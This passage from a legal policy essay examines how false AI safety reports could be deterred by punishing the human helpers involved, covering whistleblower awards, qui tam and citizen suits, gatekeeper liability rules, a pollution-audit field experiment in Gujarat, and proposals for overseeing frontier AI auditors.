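The evaluator could be liable if the developer gave the agency the evaluator's edited write-up and the evaluator knew or recklessly ignored what it was for. The lawyer's false notices went to state safety agencies, so a relator would have to connect them to the federal contract, for example by showing that the purchasing agency had asked for copies. The contractor that stored the logs caused no false claim by keeping quiet. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for state money, which would apply if a state university or agency bought the model.

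#### A relator from a testing contractor

One recent case closely resembles that of an AI evaluator. In September 2020, Ventavia Research Group hired Brook Jackson to help manage three sites where it was testing Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. According to *United States ex rel. Jackson v. United States* (Willett, 2026), Jackson repeatedly told her supervisors of her concerns about departures from the trial's rules and recommended pausing enrollment. About two weeks after she started, she reported her concerns to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the same day for not being a "good fit".

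Jackson sued Pfizer, Ventavia and Icon, a company that managed the trials. She alleged that false data had led the FDA to authorize the vaccine and that the defendants had thereby caused the government to buy it. The government at first declined to join but later intervened to end the case, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with demands for documents. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, without having to decide whether a testing contractor could be liable on her theory.

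It also upheld the dismissal of her claim that Ventavia had fired her in retaliation. The trial judge had found that she did not adequately allege any activity the Act protects, or that Ventavia knew of it. The Act protects efforts to stop false claims, so an AI tester who complains only about sloppy procedures may not be protected.

The government's power to end a suit protects defendants from weak claims, but it also limits a relator's independence. An administration that thought a suit against an AI evaluator was bad for innovation could try to stop it. Under the Supreme Court's 2023 *Polansky* decision, courts must allow the dismissal in "all but the most exceptional cases". An SEC informant has even less control, because only the agency can bring a case.

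### Citizen suits

The Clean Air Act lets any person sue a company that violates an emission standard. The plaintiff must first give 60 days' notice to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the state and the company. If the EPA or the state files its own case in court and pursues it diligently, the plaintiff can't bring a separate suit but can join the government's case in federal court. If neither does, the plaintiff can sue, and the EPA can still intervene later. The plaintiff can recover legal fees but gets no share of the penalties, which go to the government.

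Citizen groups rarely have secret information. They often rely on emissions data that companies must make public, and they contribute the time to read it. A similar AI law would suit the Midas Project, which compared OpenAI's published commitments with its published assessments. Under such a law, the group could notify California's Attorney General and sue after 60 days if he did nothing. It could not do much about the lawyer's false notice in the invented case, because it would never see it.

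A citizen suit also can be brought against a helper only if the underlying law gives the helper a duty. The Clean Air Act prohibits selling parts that defeat a vehicle's emission controls, so suppliers can face these suits. Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, a campaign group, sued the businesses behind the television show *Diesel Brothers* for selling such parts and altered trucks. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the group to sue only over violations that contributed to pollution in the area where its members lived. SB 53 gives auditors and lawyers no comparable duty, so adding a citizen suit provision to it would add cases only against developers.

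The Utah ruling also points to a problem with suing over false safety reports. A plaintiff in federal court must have suffered a personal injury, and a false report may not have caused one. Qui tam suits avoid this problem because the relator sues over the government's loss.

### Who detects fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identifies who first brought each one to light. Of the cases that companies did not disclose themselves, employees detected 17 percent, journalists and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent.

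In health care, the government pays many of the bills, so employees can bring qui tam suits. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent in others. Awards may not explain all of this large gap, since health care's billing rules may also make fraud easier for employees to recognize. But the employees who revealed fraud had good reason to want money, since 82 percent of those whose names became public said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their responsibilities changed.

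Later work strengthens the causal claim. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, found that relators filed more suits after appeals courts made False Claims Act suits more rewarding for them. The government also joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in settlements, which suggests that the additional suits were not mostly meritless. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, compared companies that became newly exposed to whistleblower awards in 2010 with companies that state laws had already exposed. They estimated that the new program reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent.

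All three studies cover only detected frauds, and they concern companies' own misconduct. It is unclear whether awards expose outside helpers as effectively. At an evaluation firm, only three or four people may know about a deleted result, so the client could easily guess who reported it.

### Bad tips and late tips

Critics say that awards attract people who care more about money than about the public. Congress accepted this from the start. Senator Jacob Howard, who sponsored the False Claims Act in 1863, described it as "setting a rogue to catch a rogue". The Act still lets a person who took part in a fraud collect an award. A court can reduce the share of someone who planned the fraud, and anyone convicted for their role in it gets nothing. An evaluator's manager who deleted a result on a client's orders might be able to sue the client.

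For a small AI evaluator, a whistleblower award program would be much safer than qui tam suits, because the agency would deal with the bad tips. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, according to the agency's annual report. Those two people's tips wasted some staff time, but no company had to answer them. A weak qui tam suit costs more, because the defendant has to hire lawyers if the government neither joins the suit nor dismisses it. Relators filed a record 980 qui tam suits in fiscal year 2024 and nearly 1,300 in fiscal year 2025, according to National Law Review's *Back to Status Quo*.

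An informant who earns a percentage may also wait for the damages to grow. Under the example contract of $2 million a month, the agency would have paid $6 million after three months. If a court counted all of it as loss and tripled it, a relator whose case the government joined would get $2.7 million to $4.5 million. After two years, the relator would get $21.6 million to $36 million by the same calculation. While the informant waited, the agency would be using a model whose monitoring had failed.

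Two rules discourage whistleblowers from waiting to report. Only the first relator to file over a given fraud can collect, and the SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay. The first rule is a weaker deterrent when few people know about the fraud, which is likely at an evaluation firm. A state AI award could avoid rewarding delay by paying a percentage of a penalty that does not grow with time, or by paying more for a tip that arrives before the false report has done any harm.

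Companies also complain that awards tempt employees to skip internal reporting, which could have fixed the problem sooner. Dey and colleagues found that most relators had reported internally before they sued, as Jackson did. In the invented case, an internal report would have gone to managers who already knew about the problem.

### The constitutional challenge

Clarissa Zafirov, a family physician in Florida, sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they had given Medicare, the federal health insurance program, false diagnosis codes to collect higher payments. In September 2024 a federal trial judge, Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, dismissed the case. She held that relators exercise so much federal power that they are officers of the United States, and that Zafirov had not been appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires.

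The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighboring states, reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. Judge Branch wrote that an officer must hold a continuing position and that a relator does not. A relator's role ends with the case, only the government can take it over, and the only pay is a one-time share of any recovery. She compared relators to a surgeon who was found not to be an officer in an 1879 Supreme Court case. He examined pension applicants when they turned up, which might be fifty times a year or never.

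The ruling revived Zafirov's suit, but the Eleventh Circuit sent two of the defendants' other constitutional arguments back to the trial court. The first is that relators exercise executive power that the Constitution gives to the President alone. The second is that the President can't supervise relators closely enough to ensure that they enforce the law faithfully. The government's power to dismiss, which *Jackson* shows is real, is probably the best answer to the second argument, since a President who can end almost any qui tam suit has a good deal of control over it.

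The debate over whether qui tam suits are constitutional is "far from over", according to Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality*. Three Supreme Court justices have expressed doubts about the suits, and National Law Review notes that it takes four to accept a case. A separate Third Circuit appeal of a verdict of more than $1.6 billion raises the same question, but the judges referred that case to mediation, so they may never rule on it.

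Other options would remain even if the defendants won completely. The SEC's awards don't raise the problem, because government lawyers bring the cases. States should still be able to let relators sue in the state's name under state law, because the clauses in dispute concern the President's powers.

### Who could report a helper

In the invented case, the evaluator's tester knows that a result is missing. An engineer at the log contractor has seen the altered logs, and a junior auditor may have read them. The best witness against the lawyer is probably an employee of the developer who told him the truth and later read his draft. Most of these people do not work for the developer, which is a problem because whistleblower laws usually protect employees from their own employer.

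SB 53 builds on California's general whistleblower law. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, any employee who reasonably believes that a developer has broken SB 53 can report it to the government, and the employer may not retaliate. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. It is unclear how many of a developer's staff fit that description. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel and brief the board on the reports every quarter.

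LawAI notes that neither independent contractors nor evaluation firms are protected. The evaluator's tester is an employee, so California's general whistleblower law should protect her from retaliation by her own firm if she reports a violation. But it doesn't stop the developer from canceling the firm's contract in retaliation. Her manager knows this, so he has a reason to keep her quiet even if he had no part in deleting the result. New York's general whistleblower law also covers individual independent contractors, but not a contracting company that loses a client.

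In Illinois, staff of developers and auditors can use the state's general Whistleblower Act alongside SB 315. The Act protects employees who report to the government what they believe in good faith to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Of the AI laws, only AB 1405 is aimed at auditors' own staff, but it will not help anyone until registration begins in 2029.

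| | California: SB 53 and general law | Illinois: SB 315 and general law | California: AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's employees | Protected for reporting violations; some also for reporting catastrophic danger | Protected for reporting violations or a substantial and specific danger | Not covered |
| Independent contractors | Generally not protected | Generally not protected | Not covered |
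| Staff of auditors and evaluators | General law protects them from their own employer | General law protects them from their own employer | Employees of registered auditors protected from their employer |
| Award for a successful tip | None | None | None |

AB 1405 contains no fine, so there would be no money to share with informants. SB 53 and SB 315 have penalties but give informants no part of them. LawAI notes that California's fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is only $10,000, or 1 percent of the maximum penalty for other violations of SB 53. An employee can sue for damages over retaliation, but damages at best restore what the employee has lost.

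A legislature could fix the most serious gap by forbidding developers to punish an outside firm because the firm or one of its staff reported a violation. It could also copy an SEC rule against agreements that stop people from contacting the agency. Sayidali and colleagues recount that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in a June 2024 open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Evaluators sign such agreements too. The size of any award should depend partly on how much it changes a helper's fear of getting caught.

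### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. This is a much lower threshold than SB 53's catastrophic risk standard. An evaluator's employee who believed a model could seriously injure ten people would not have to argue that it could injure more than 50.

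In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment extends them to contractors, while Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reads the original bill as already covering independent contractors. Either version would help a tester working as an individual contractor more than California law does, but neither provides for an award.

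Grassley tried in late September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that a Senate vote to begin debating the defense bill failed on July 14, by 50 votes to 46 (it needed 60). By mid-November, Congress had still not agreed on a final text.

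A third proposal could replace the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte and his co-author have split their Great American AI Act into 11 bills, and the safety provisions are in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations, and that the wider package would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. If Congress does this, incident reports would go to a federal body and more testers would work under federal rules, so any protection or award for reporting someone who helped a developer misreport would also have to come from Congress. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

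## What makes a helper refuse: penalties, detection and pay

Whistleblower awards can expose people who have already helped with a false report, but they do more good if fear of exposure makes a helper refuse at the outset. A simple model compares what the helper stands to gain and lose. Someone who cares only about money will assist if

G > p(F + R)

where G is the gain from assisting, p is the chance of a sanction, F is the penalty, and R is the future business that the helper would lose.

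Suppose a law firm would earn $4 million from a developer that wants it to draft a false incident notice. If the state proves what happened, the firm will pay a $1 million penalty and lose $30 million of business from other clients. If the chance of that is 10 percent, the expected cost is $3.1 million, so the lawyer in charge helps. At 20 percent, it is $6.2 million, and he refuses. The gain and the expected cost are equal at about 13 percent.

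Raising the penalty would have little effect on this firm. At a 10 percent chance of a sanction, the lawyer would refuse only if the penalty exceeded $10 million. With the penalty left at $1 million, raising the chance by three percentage points would be enough. But a consultant who plans to retire after the job has no future business to lose, so he would take the $4 million even if he were certain to pay the $1 million penalty.

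The chance of a sanction is the chance that someone discovers the help multiplied by the chance that the state can then prove its case. If these are 40 percent and 25 percent, the overall chance is 10 percent. An award for tips that doubled the chance of discovery would raise it to 20 percent, and so would a record-keeping rule that doubled the chance of proof. For advisers, the overall chance seems low at present. Eckstein and Shapira, who study the outside firms that companies hire to help them obey the law, write that these firms are rarely accountable when compliance fails.

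The model treats a firm as one person, which can be misleading. A partner might collect a bonus for keeping the developer's account and retire before the firm loses its other clients. Penalizing the partner personally, or banning them from this kind of work, would affect the decision more directly than fining the firm.

### When the client or an insurer pays

A penalty deters less if somebody else will pay it. Suppose a consultant with few other clients would gain $4 million by helping, but would have a 20 percent chance of paying a $30 million penalty and losing $1 million of business. Her expected cost is $6.2 million, the same as the law firm's, so she refuses. If the developer promises to reimburse 90 percent of any penalty, her expected cost falls to $800,000 and she helps. The same promise would save the law firm only $180,000, because most of its loss would be business from other clients,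 which the promise doesn't cover.

Promises like this, called indemnities, are common in finance. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), Partnoy observed that investment banks rarely paid damages for securities fraud, partly because the companies whose shares they sold generally indemnified them.

Courts don't always enforce indemnities. In *Globus v. Law Research Service* (1969), the federal appeals court in New York refused to let an investment bank collect on its indemnity because the bank knew the offering document was misleading. California's Civil Code also voids a promise to indemnify someone for a future act that the person knows is unlawful. But a developer that wants a helper to stay quiet may pay voluntarily, and if the helper settles without admitting knowledge, no court will decide whether the promise was valid.

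Insurance matters more for carelessness than for fraud, which policies typically exclude. It can cover most of the damages a careless evaluator owes, which weakens the evaluator's incentive to take care. An insurer can restore some of that incentive by inspecting the evaluator's work and charging higher premiums if it is sloppy. A legislature could also require helpers to pay a fixed share of any penalty, perhaps a fifth, from their own money.

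### Which outsiders can stop a false report

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asks when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither committed nor mainly benefited from but might have been able to prevent. He sets out four conditions under which this is likely to work:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
- Private incentives, such as the outsider's concern for its reputation, are missing or too weak.
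- The outsider can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could hire.
- Legal rules can lead the outsider to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The condition about penalties is probably met for AI developers, whose penalties are small relative to their revenue.

Whether reputation is too weak is more disputed. Many legal scholars have assumed that auditors and banks turn away dishonest clients to protect their own reputations. Partnoy asks why reputation should keep these firms honest if it does not keep their clients honest, since both can profit now from a false statement and face the consequences later. He also argues that regulation can create demand for a firm's approval even if nobody trusts the firm. Illinois's audit requirement could have this effect from 2028, because large developers will have to buy an audit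 whether or not the public trusts the auditor. A reputation for leniency might even attract clients, in which case a lenient auditor would risk losing much less than $30 million of business.

The condition about prevention excludes most of the helpers in the invented case. If the lawyer refuses to draft a false notice, the developer can ask another lawyer or write it itself. The log contractor has no say over the notice. The auditor has more power because Illinois requires a signed audit, but the developer can look for someone else to sign. The evaluator can refuse to edit its write-up but can't make the developer publish the result.

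The evaluator can also detect a lie more easily than the auditor can. It already knows what its own tests found, so it can spot a missing result with almost no effort, while the auditor has to search records that the developer controls. The auditor has more power to block a lie, but a legislature could give the evaluator some of that power by requiring its signature on any published summary of its tests.

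Without a change like that, it makes little sense to hold most of these helpers responsible for everything their client reports. Punishing a lawyer for knowingly drafting a lie is easier to justify, because the justification doesn't depend on whether his refusal would have stopped the client.

### What the helper must have known

A rule that punishes only helpers who know about a deception can reward them for not asking questions. Suppose a developer asks an evaluator, whose fee is $400,000, to drop a result, and the evaluator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the request is deceptive. If it asks for the reason and learns that the request is deceptive, it must refuse and lose the fee, so asking has an expected cost of $120,000. If it doesn't ask, it keeps the fee, and a plaintiff would have to prove willful blindness to hold it liable.

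One alternative is to require gatekeepers to report their suspicions to a regulator, as banks must do with suspected money laundering. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes such a proposal as promising because it would make a "head-in-the-sand" approach harder. Gatekeepers would have to act at a lower threshold and earlier, before their ties to the client became strong. Those that reported would be immune from later suits as long as they continued to act in good faith.

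Immunity gives a nervous auditor a reason to report almost everything. American financial institutions file millions of reports about suspicious transactions every year, more than officials can investigate. There are far fewer frontier developers than bank customers, so a state agency could probably read every report about them. The greater danger is that developers would tell their auditors less.

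Negligence liability gives the evaluator a reason to ask questions, because ignorance is no defense if a careful evaluator would have found out. Common practice isn't a complete defense either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. The paper argues that voluntary AI standards, such as the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could help courts decide what is reasonable. An evaluator that let a client remove results could then be negligent even if its competitors did the same.

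The main problem with a negligence standard is that each case requires an argument about how much care was enough. Firms prepare for that argument by creating paperwork and limiting what they promise. Partnoy complains that law firms spend "untold hours" investigating securities offerings and then give extraordinarily narrow opinions. An AI auditor might similarly fill its report with disclaimers, which would protect the auditor but make the report less useful.

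Strict liability avoids the argument by making the gatekeeper pay regardless of care. In theory, an auditor would then make any check that cost less than the losses it prevented. But Assaf Hamdani, a law professor, pointed out in his 2003 article *Gatekeeper Liability* that a gatekeeper unable to tell honest clients from dishonest ones has to charge all of them for the risk. If one of an auditor's ten clients will cause a $20 million judgment, the auditor must add $2 million to each client's fee. If three honest clients leave, the extra charge rises to nearly $2.9 million each, which may drive out more honest clients. Large developers in Illinois could not avoid the required audit, but they could stop paying for voluntary tests.

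#### Limiting strict liability

Partnoy proposes a form of strict liability in which the gatekeeper pays only a percentage of what its client pays in a settlement or judgment. The gatekeeper would negotiate the percentage in advance and disclose it to investors. The law would set a minimum, such as the gatekeeper's fee or between 1 and 5 percent. The gatekeeper could not use its own investigation as a defense, so the parties would not spend years arguing about that investigation. The percentage might also be informative to readers of an AI audit, since an auditor that accepted 20 percent would presumably have more confidence in its client than one that insisted on 1 percent.

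John Coffee, another law professor, proposed a different limit in *Gatekeeper Failure and Reform* (2004). He would make the gatekeeper strictly liable up to a multiple of the highest annual revenue it had recently earned from the client.

Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year from a developer, and customers win a $20 million judgment against the developer over a false safety report that the auditor approved. The most the auditor could owe under each rule is as follows, assuming a 10 percent share under Partnoy's proposal and a multiple of ten under Coffee's:

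| Rule | The auditor knew | The auditor was careless | The auditor was careful but deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for knowledge | $20 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Negligence | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| Full strict liability | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Strict liability for an agreed 10 percent | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Strict liability capped at ten times annual revenue from the client | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |

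Strict liability rules impose the same penalty on an auditor that lies as on one that the developer deceived. They give the auditor a reason to look for problems, but no extra reason to report them honestly. A legislature that adopted limited strict liability would therefore need a separate and much larger penalty for knowing lies, and the limit should not apply to that penalty.

The percentage rule also works badly for false incident notices, because what the helper owes depends on what the developer pays. Ten percent of a $1 million state penalty is only $100,000. After a disaster that cost $1 billion, even 5 percent would be $50 million, enough to bankrupt a small evaluator that had done nothing wrong.

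### How too much liability drives out honest auditors

Suppose an honest auditor would earn $300,000 on an engagement but thinks there is a 2 percent chance that a court will wrongly blame it for a client's deception and order it to pay $20 million. Its expected loss is $400,000, so it turns the work down. Even if it raises its fee enough to cover the expected loss, its owners may not want to risk the whole firm on one client.

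A firm with only $5 million in assets and no insurance might accept, because it can't lose more than $5 million and its expected loss is therefore $100,000. Heavy liability can therefore replace well-funded auditors with firms that have little to lose. Requiring every auditor to carry a minimum amount of insurance would reduce this problem. So would capping liability for honest mistakes. With a $3 million cap, the original auditor's expected loss would be only $60,000.

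In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that liability may lead auditors to decline work on the riskiest systems, where independent assessment is most valuable. They estimate that nonprofits and government-backed institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Among evaluators, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20.

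These auditors also cannot yet rule out deception by a client. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, the best that current practice offers, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now. Strict liability would make auditors pay for deceptions they had no practical way to find. Judging auditors by the checks they claimed to have made would be fairer.

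#### Nonprofit evaluators

A nonprofit evaluator may earn little or nothing from a test, but it still has a reason to please the developer because it needs access to the next AI system, which the developer can withhold after an embarrassing report. In the model, the gain from assisting would include the research and influence the evaluator expects from keeping its access.

This makes some penalties a poor fit. If an evaluator tests models for free, a cap based on its revenue from the client would reduce its liability to zero. A fine would come out of money that donors gave for other research, and the manager who deleted the result might lose nothing. Suspending that manager from evaluation work would be a more precise punishment. Rules that guaranteed evaluators access for a fixed period would also reduce the developer's power over them.

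#### Safe harbors

An honest auditor also faces risks. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that sues over an honest audit because it hurt the company's sales or share price. Researchers may lose their accounts if their tests violate a developer's terms of service. Either risk makes softening a report more attractive.

A safe harbor is a legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supported safe harbors for outside evaluators as a way to make developers more transparent. Brundage and colleagues would protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account suspensions if the testers disclosed problems responsibly and did not misuse confidential information. But they oppose blanket immunity and warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

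That gap would be most likely if the safe harbor also covered auditors that missed a problem, because they would have less reason to search. Protecting auditors that report a problem encourages them to speak. A state could offer strong protection to auditors that report problems and only cap damages for those that miss them. Neither protection should cover the auditor in the invented case, because it lied.

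### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, the most polluting factories there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported it to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

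The official penalties were severe. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing inaccurate reports and void its reports on other factories. Auditors also couldn't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But hardly anyone checked their readings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

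The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed about half of them under a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
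3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fund paid for accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To measure how honest auditors were under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to some of those factories near the end of the second year. Auditors there had reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The colleges found that 59 percent exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73 percent were just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

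The new system made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report a false pass. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution when the central fund paid it than when the factory did, so the improvement was not just due to better auditors joining the new system.

The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner wastewater. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator ordered or threatened a shutdown in over 70 percent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

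The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution at the new-system factories jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers did not assign the bonus at random. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39 percent of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the colleges' checks. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped.

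The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300. They caution that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the people doing the rechecks began colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

In the model's terms, Gujarat's old system carried a large penalty but almost no chance that it would be imposed. The reform raised that chance and removed much of the auditor's gain from lying, because a factory could no longer fire its auditor or reward a favorable report. Illinois bans fees that depend on an audit's result but lets the developer choose the auditor and decide whether to hire it again. Gujarat's experience suggests that this ban alone will not be enough to deter false reports.

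Rechecks could work for many AI tests. An agency could preserve a copy of the model the evaluator tested, then pay a second evaluator to repeat a random 20 percent of the tests. If a report contained five invented results and each had an independent 20 percent chance of a recheck, the chance of catching at least one would be 67 percent. The second evaluator would need the same access to the model and would have to allow for variation in its answers, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

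In the invented case, though, rechecking published results would not expose the evaluator, because it deleted a result instead of changing one. To detect the deletion, the agency would need a list of every planned test before the evaluator began. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance to prevent evaluators from changing their questions or standards after seeing the results. Comparing the same register with the published results would also show that a test was missing.

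Other parts of an AI audit are harder to repeat. Two auditors may read the same emails and honestly disagree about whether a developer substantially complied with its framework. An accuracy bonus would then reward agreement with the second auditor, who might be wrong. Bonuses would be safer if they rewarded accuracy only on factual matters, such as how many tests the developer ran or whether its monitoring was switched on.

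Random assignment would also need adjusting, because evaluators specialize in different dangers and an agency might have only two or three suitable candidates. A new auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where starting a new relationship is expensive. A three-year assignment that the developer could not end early would give the auditor time to learn and some freedom to criticize.

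Even honest audits might not change what developers do. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A developer that faces a $1 million penalty and can keep using its model after an unfavorable audit has much less reason to change.

### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron's collapse to inspect financial auditors. It would set standards, accredit auditors and inspect their work, sometimes by having another auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, impose fines and refer serious violations for enforcement. A government would approve its standards, but as a private body it could pay its staff more than government salaries.

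The inspections are probably the most useful part, because they would raise the chance of catching a dishonest auditor. But an inspection deters much less if the auditor knows which files the inspectors will read. Former staff of the accounting board leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to KPMG, which the board inspected, and KPMG employees used them to review and revise their audit files. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and other misconduct. An AI oversight body would have to hire from the same few hundred people as the auditors and developers, which would make leaks and favoritism harder to prevent. Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders significant representation on the oversight board to guard against industry control.

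They also want lead auditors to own no direct shares in the developers they audit, and other team members to disclose any shares they hold. Audit firms should avoid depending too much on one client. The usual warning level in other industries is 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic with so few frontier developers. An auditor with five equal clients would earn 20 percent of its fees from each.

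On payment, they urge research into alternatives, including a regulator-run fund, an industry levy, and payment by insurers or business customers, but do not recommend one. A regulator's fund is closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate information about the risks they cover, but only up to the policy limit. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 million loses the same amount in a $10 million accident as in a $1 billion disaster. It may also care little about a false incident notice that doesn't lead to a claim. If developers could choose their insurers, they could look for one that hired lenient auditors.

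The proposed safe harbors have a similar weakness. An auditor would qualify by following established best practices, but Brundage and colleagues say that there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for frontier AI audits. If auditors wrote the criteria themselves, they could make the protection easy to get. Some of the coauthors work for evaluation groups or for a company that insures AI risks, which could benefit from a larger audit market and from protection against lawsuits. The oversight body should therefore include people with no stake in the business when it writes the conditions.

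The proposals would do little to deter the lawyer in the invented case. An oversight body can threaten to withdraw the accreditation and future access to models that an auditor needs, but the lawyer needs neither. He is more likely to refuse if the state can discover who drafted the notice, take away more than he earned from it, and refer him to the authority that licenses him.
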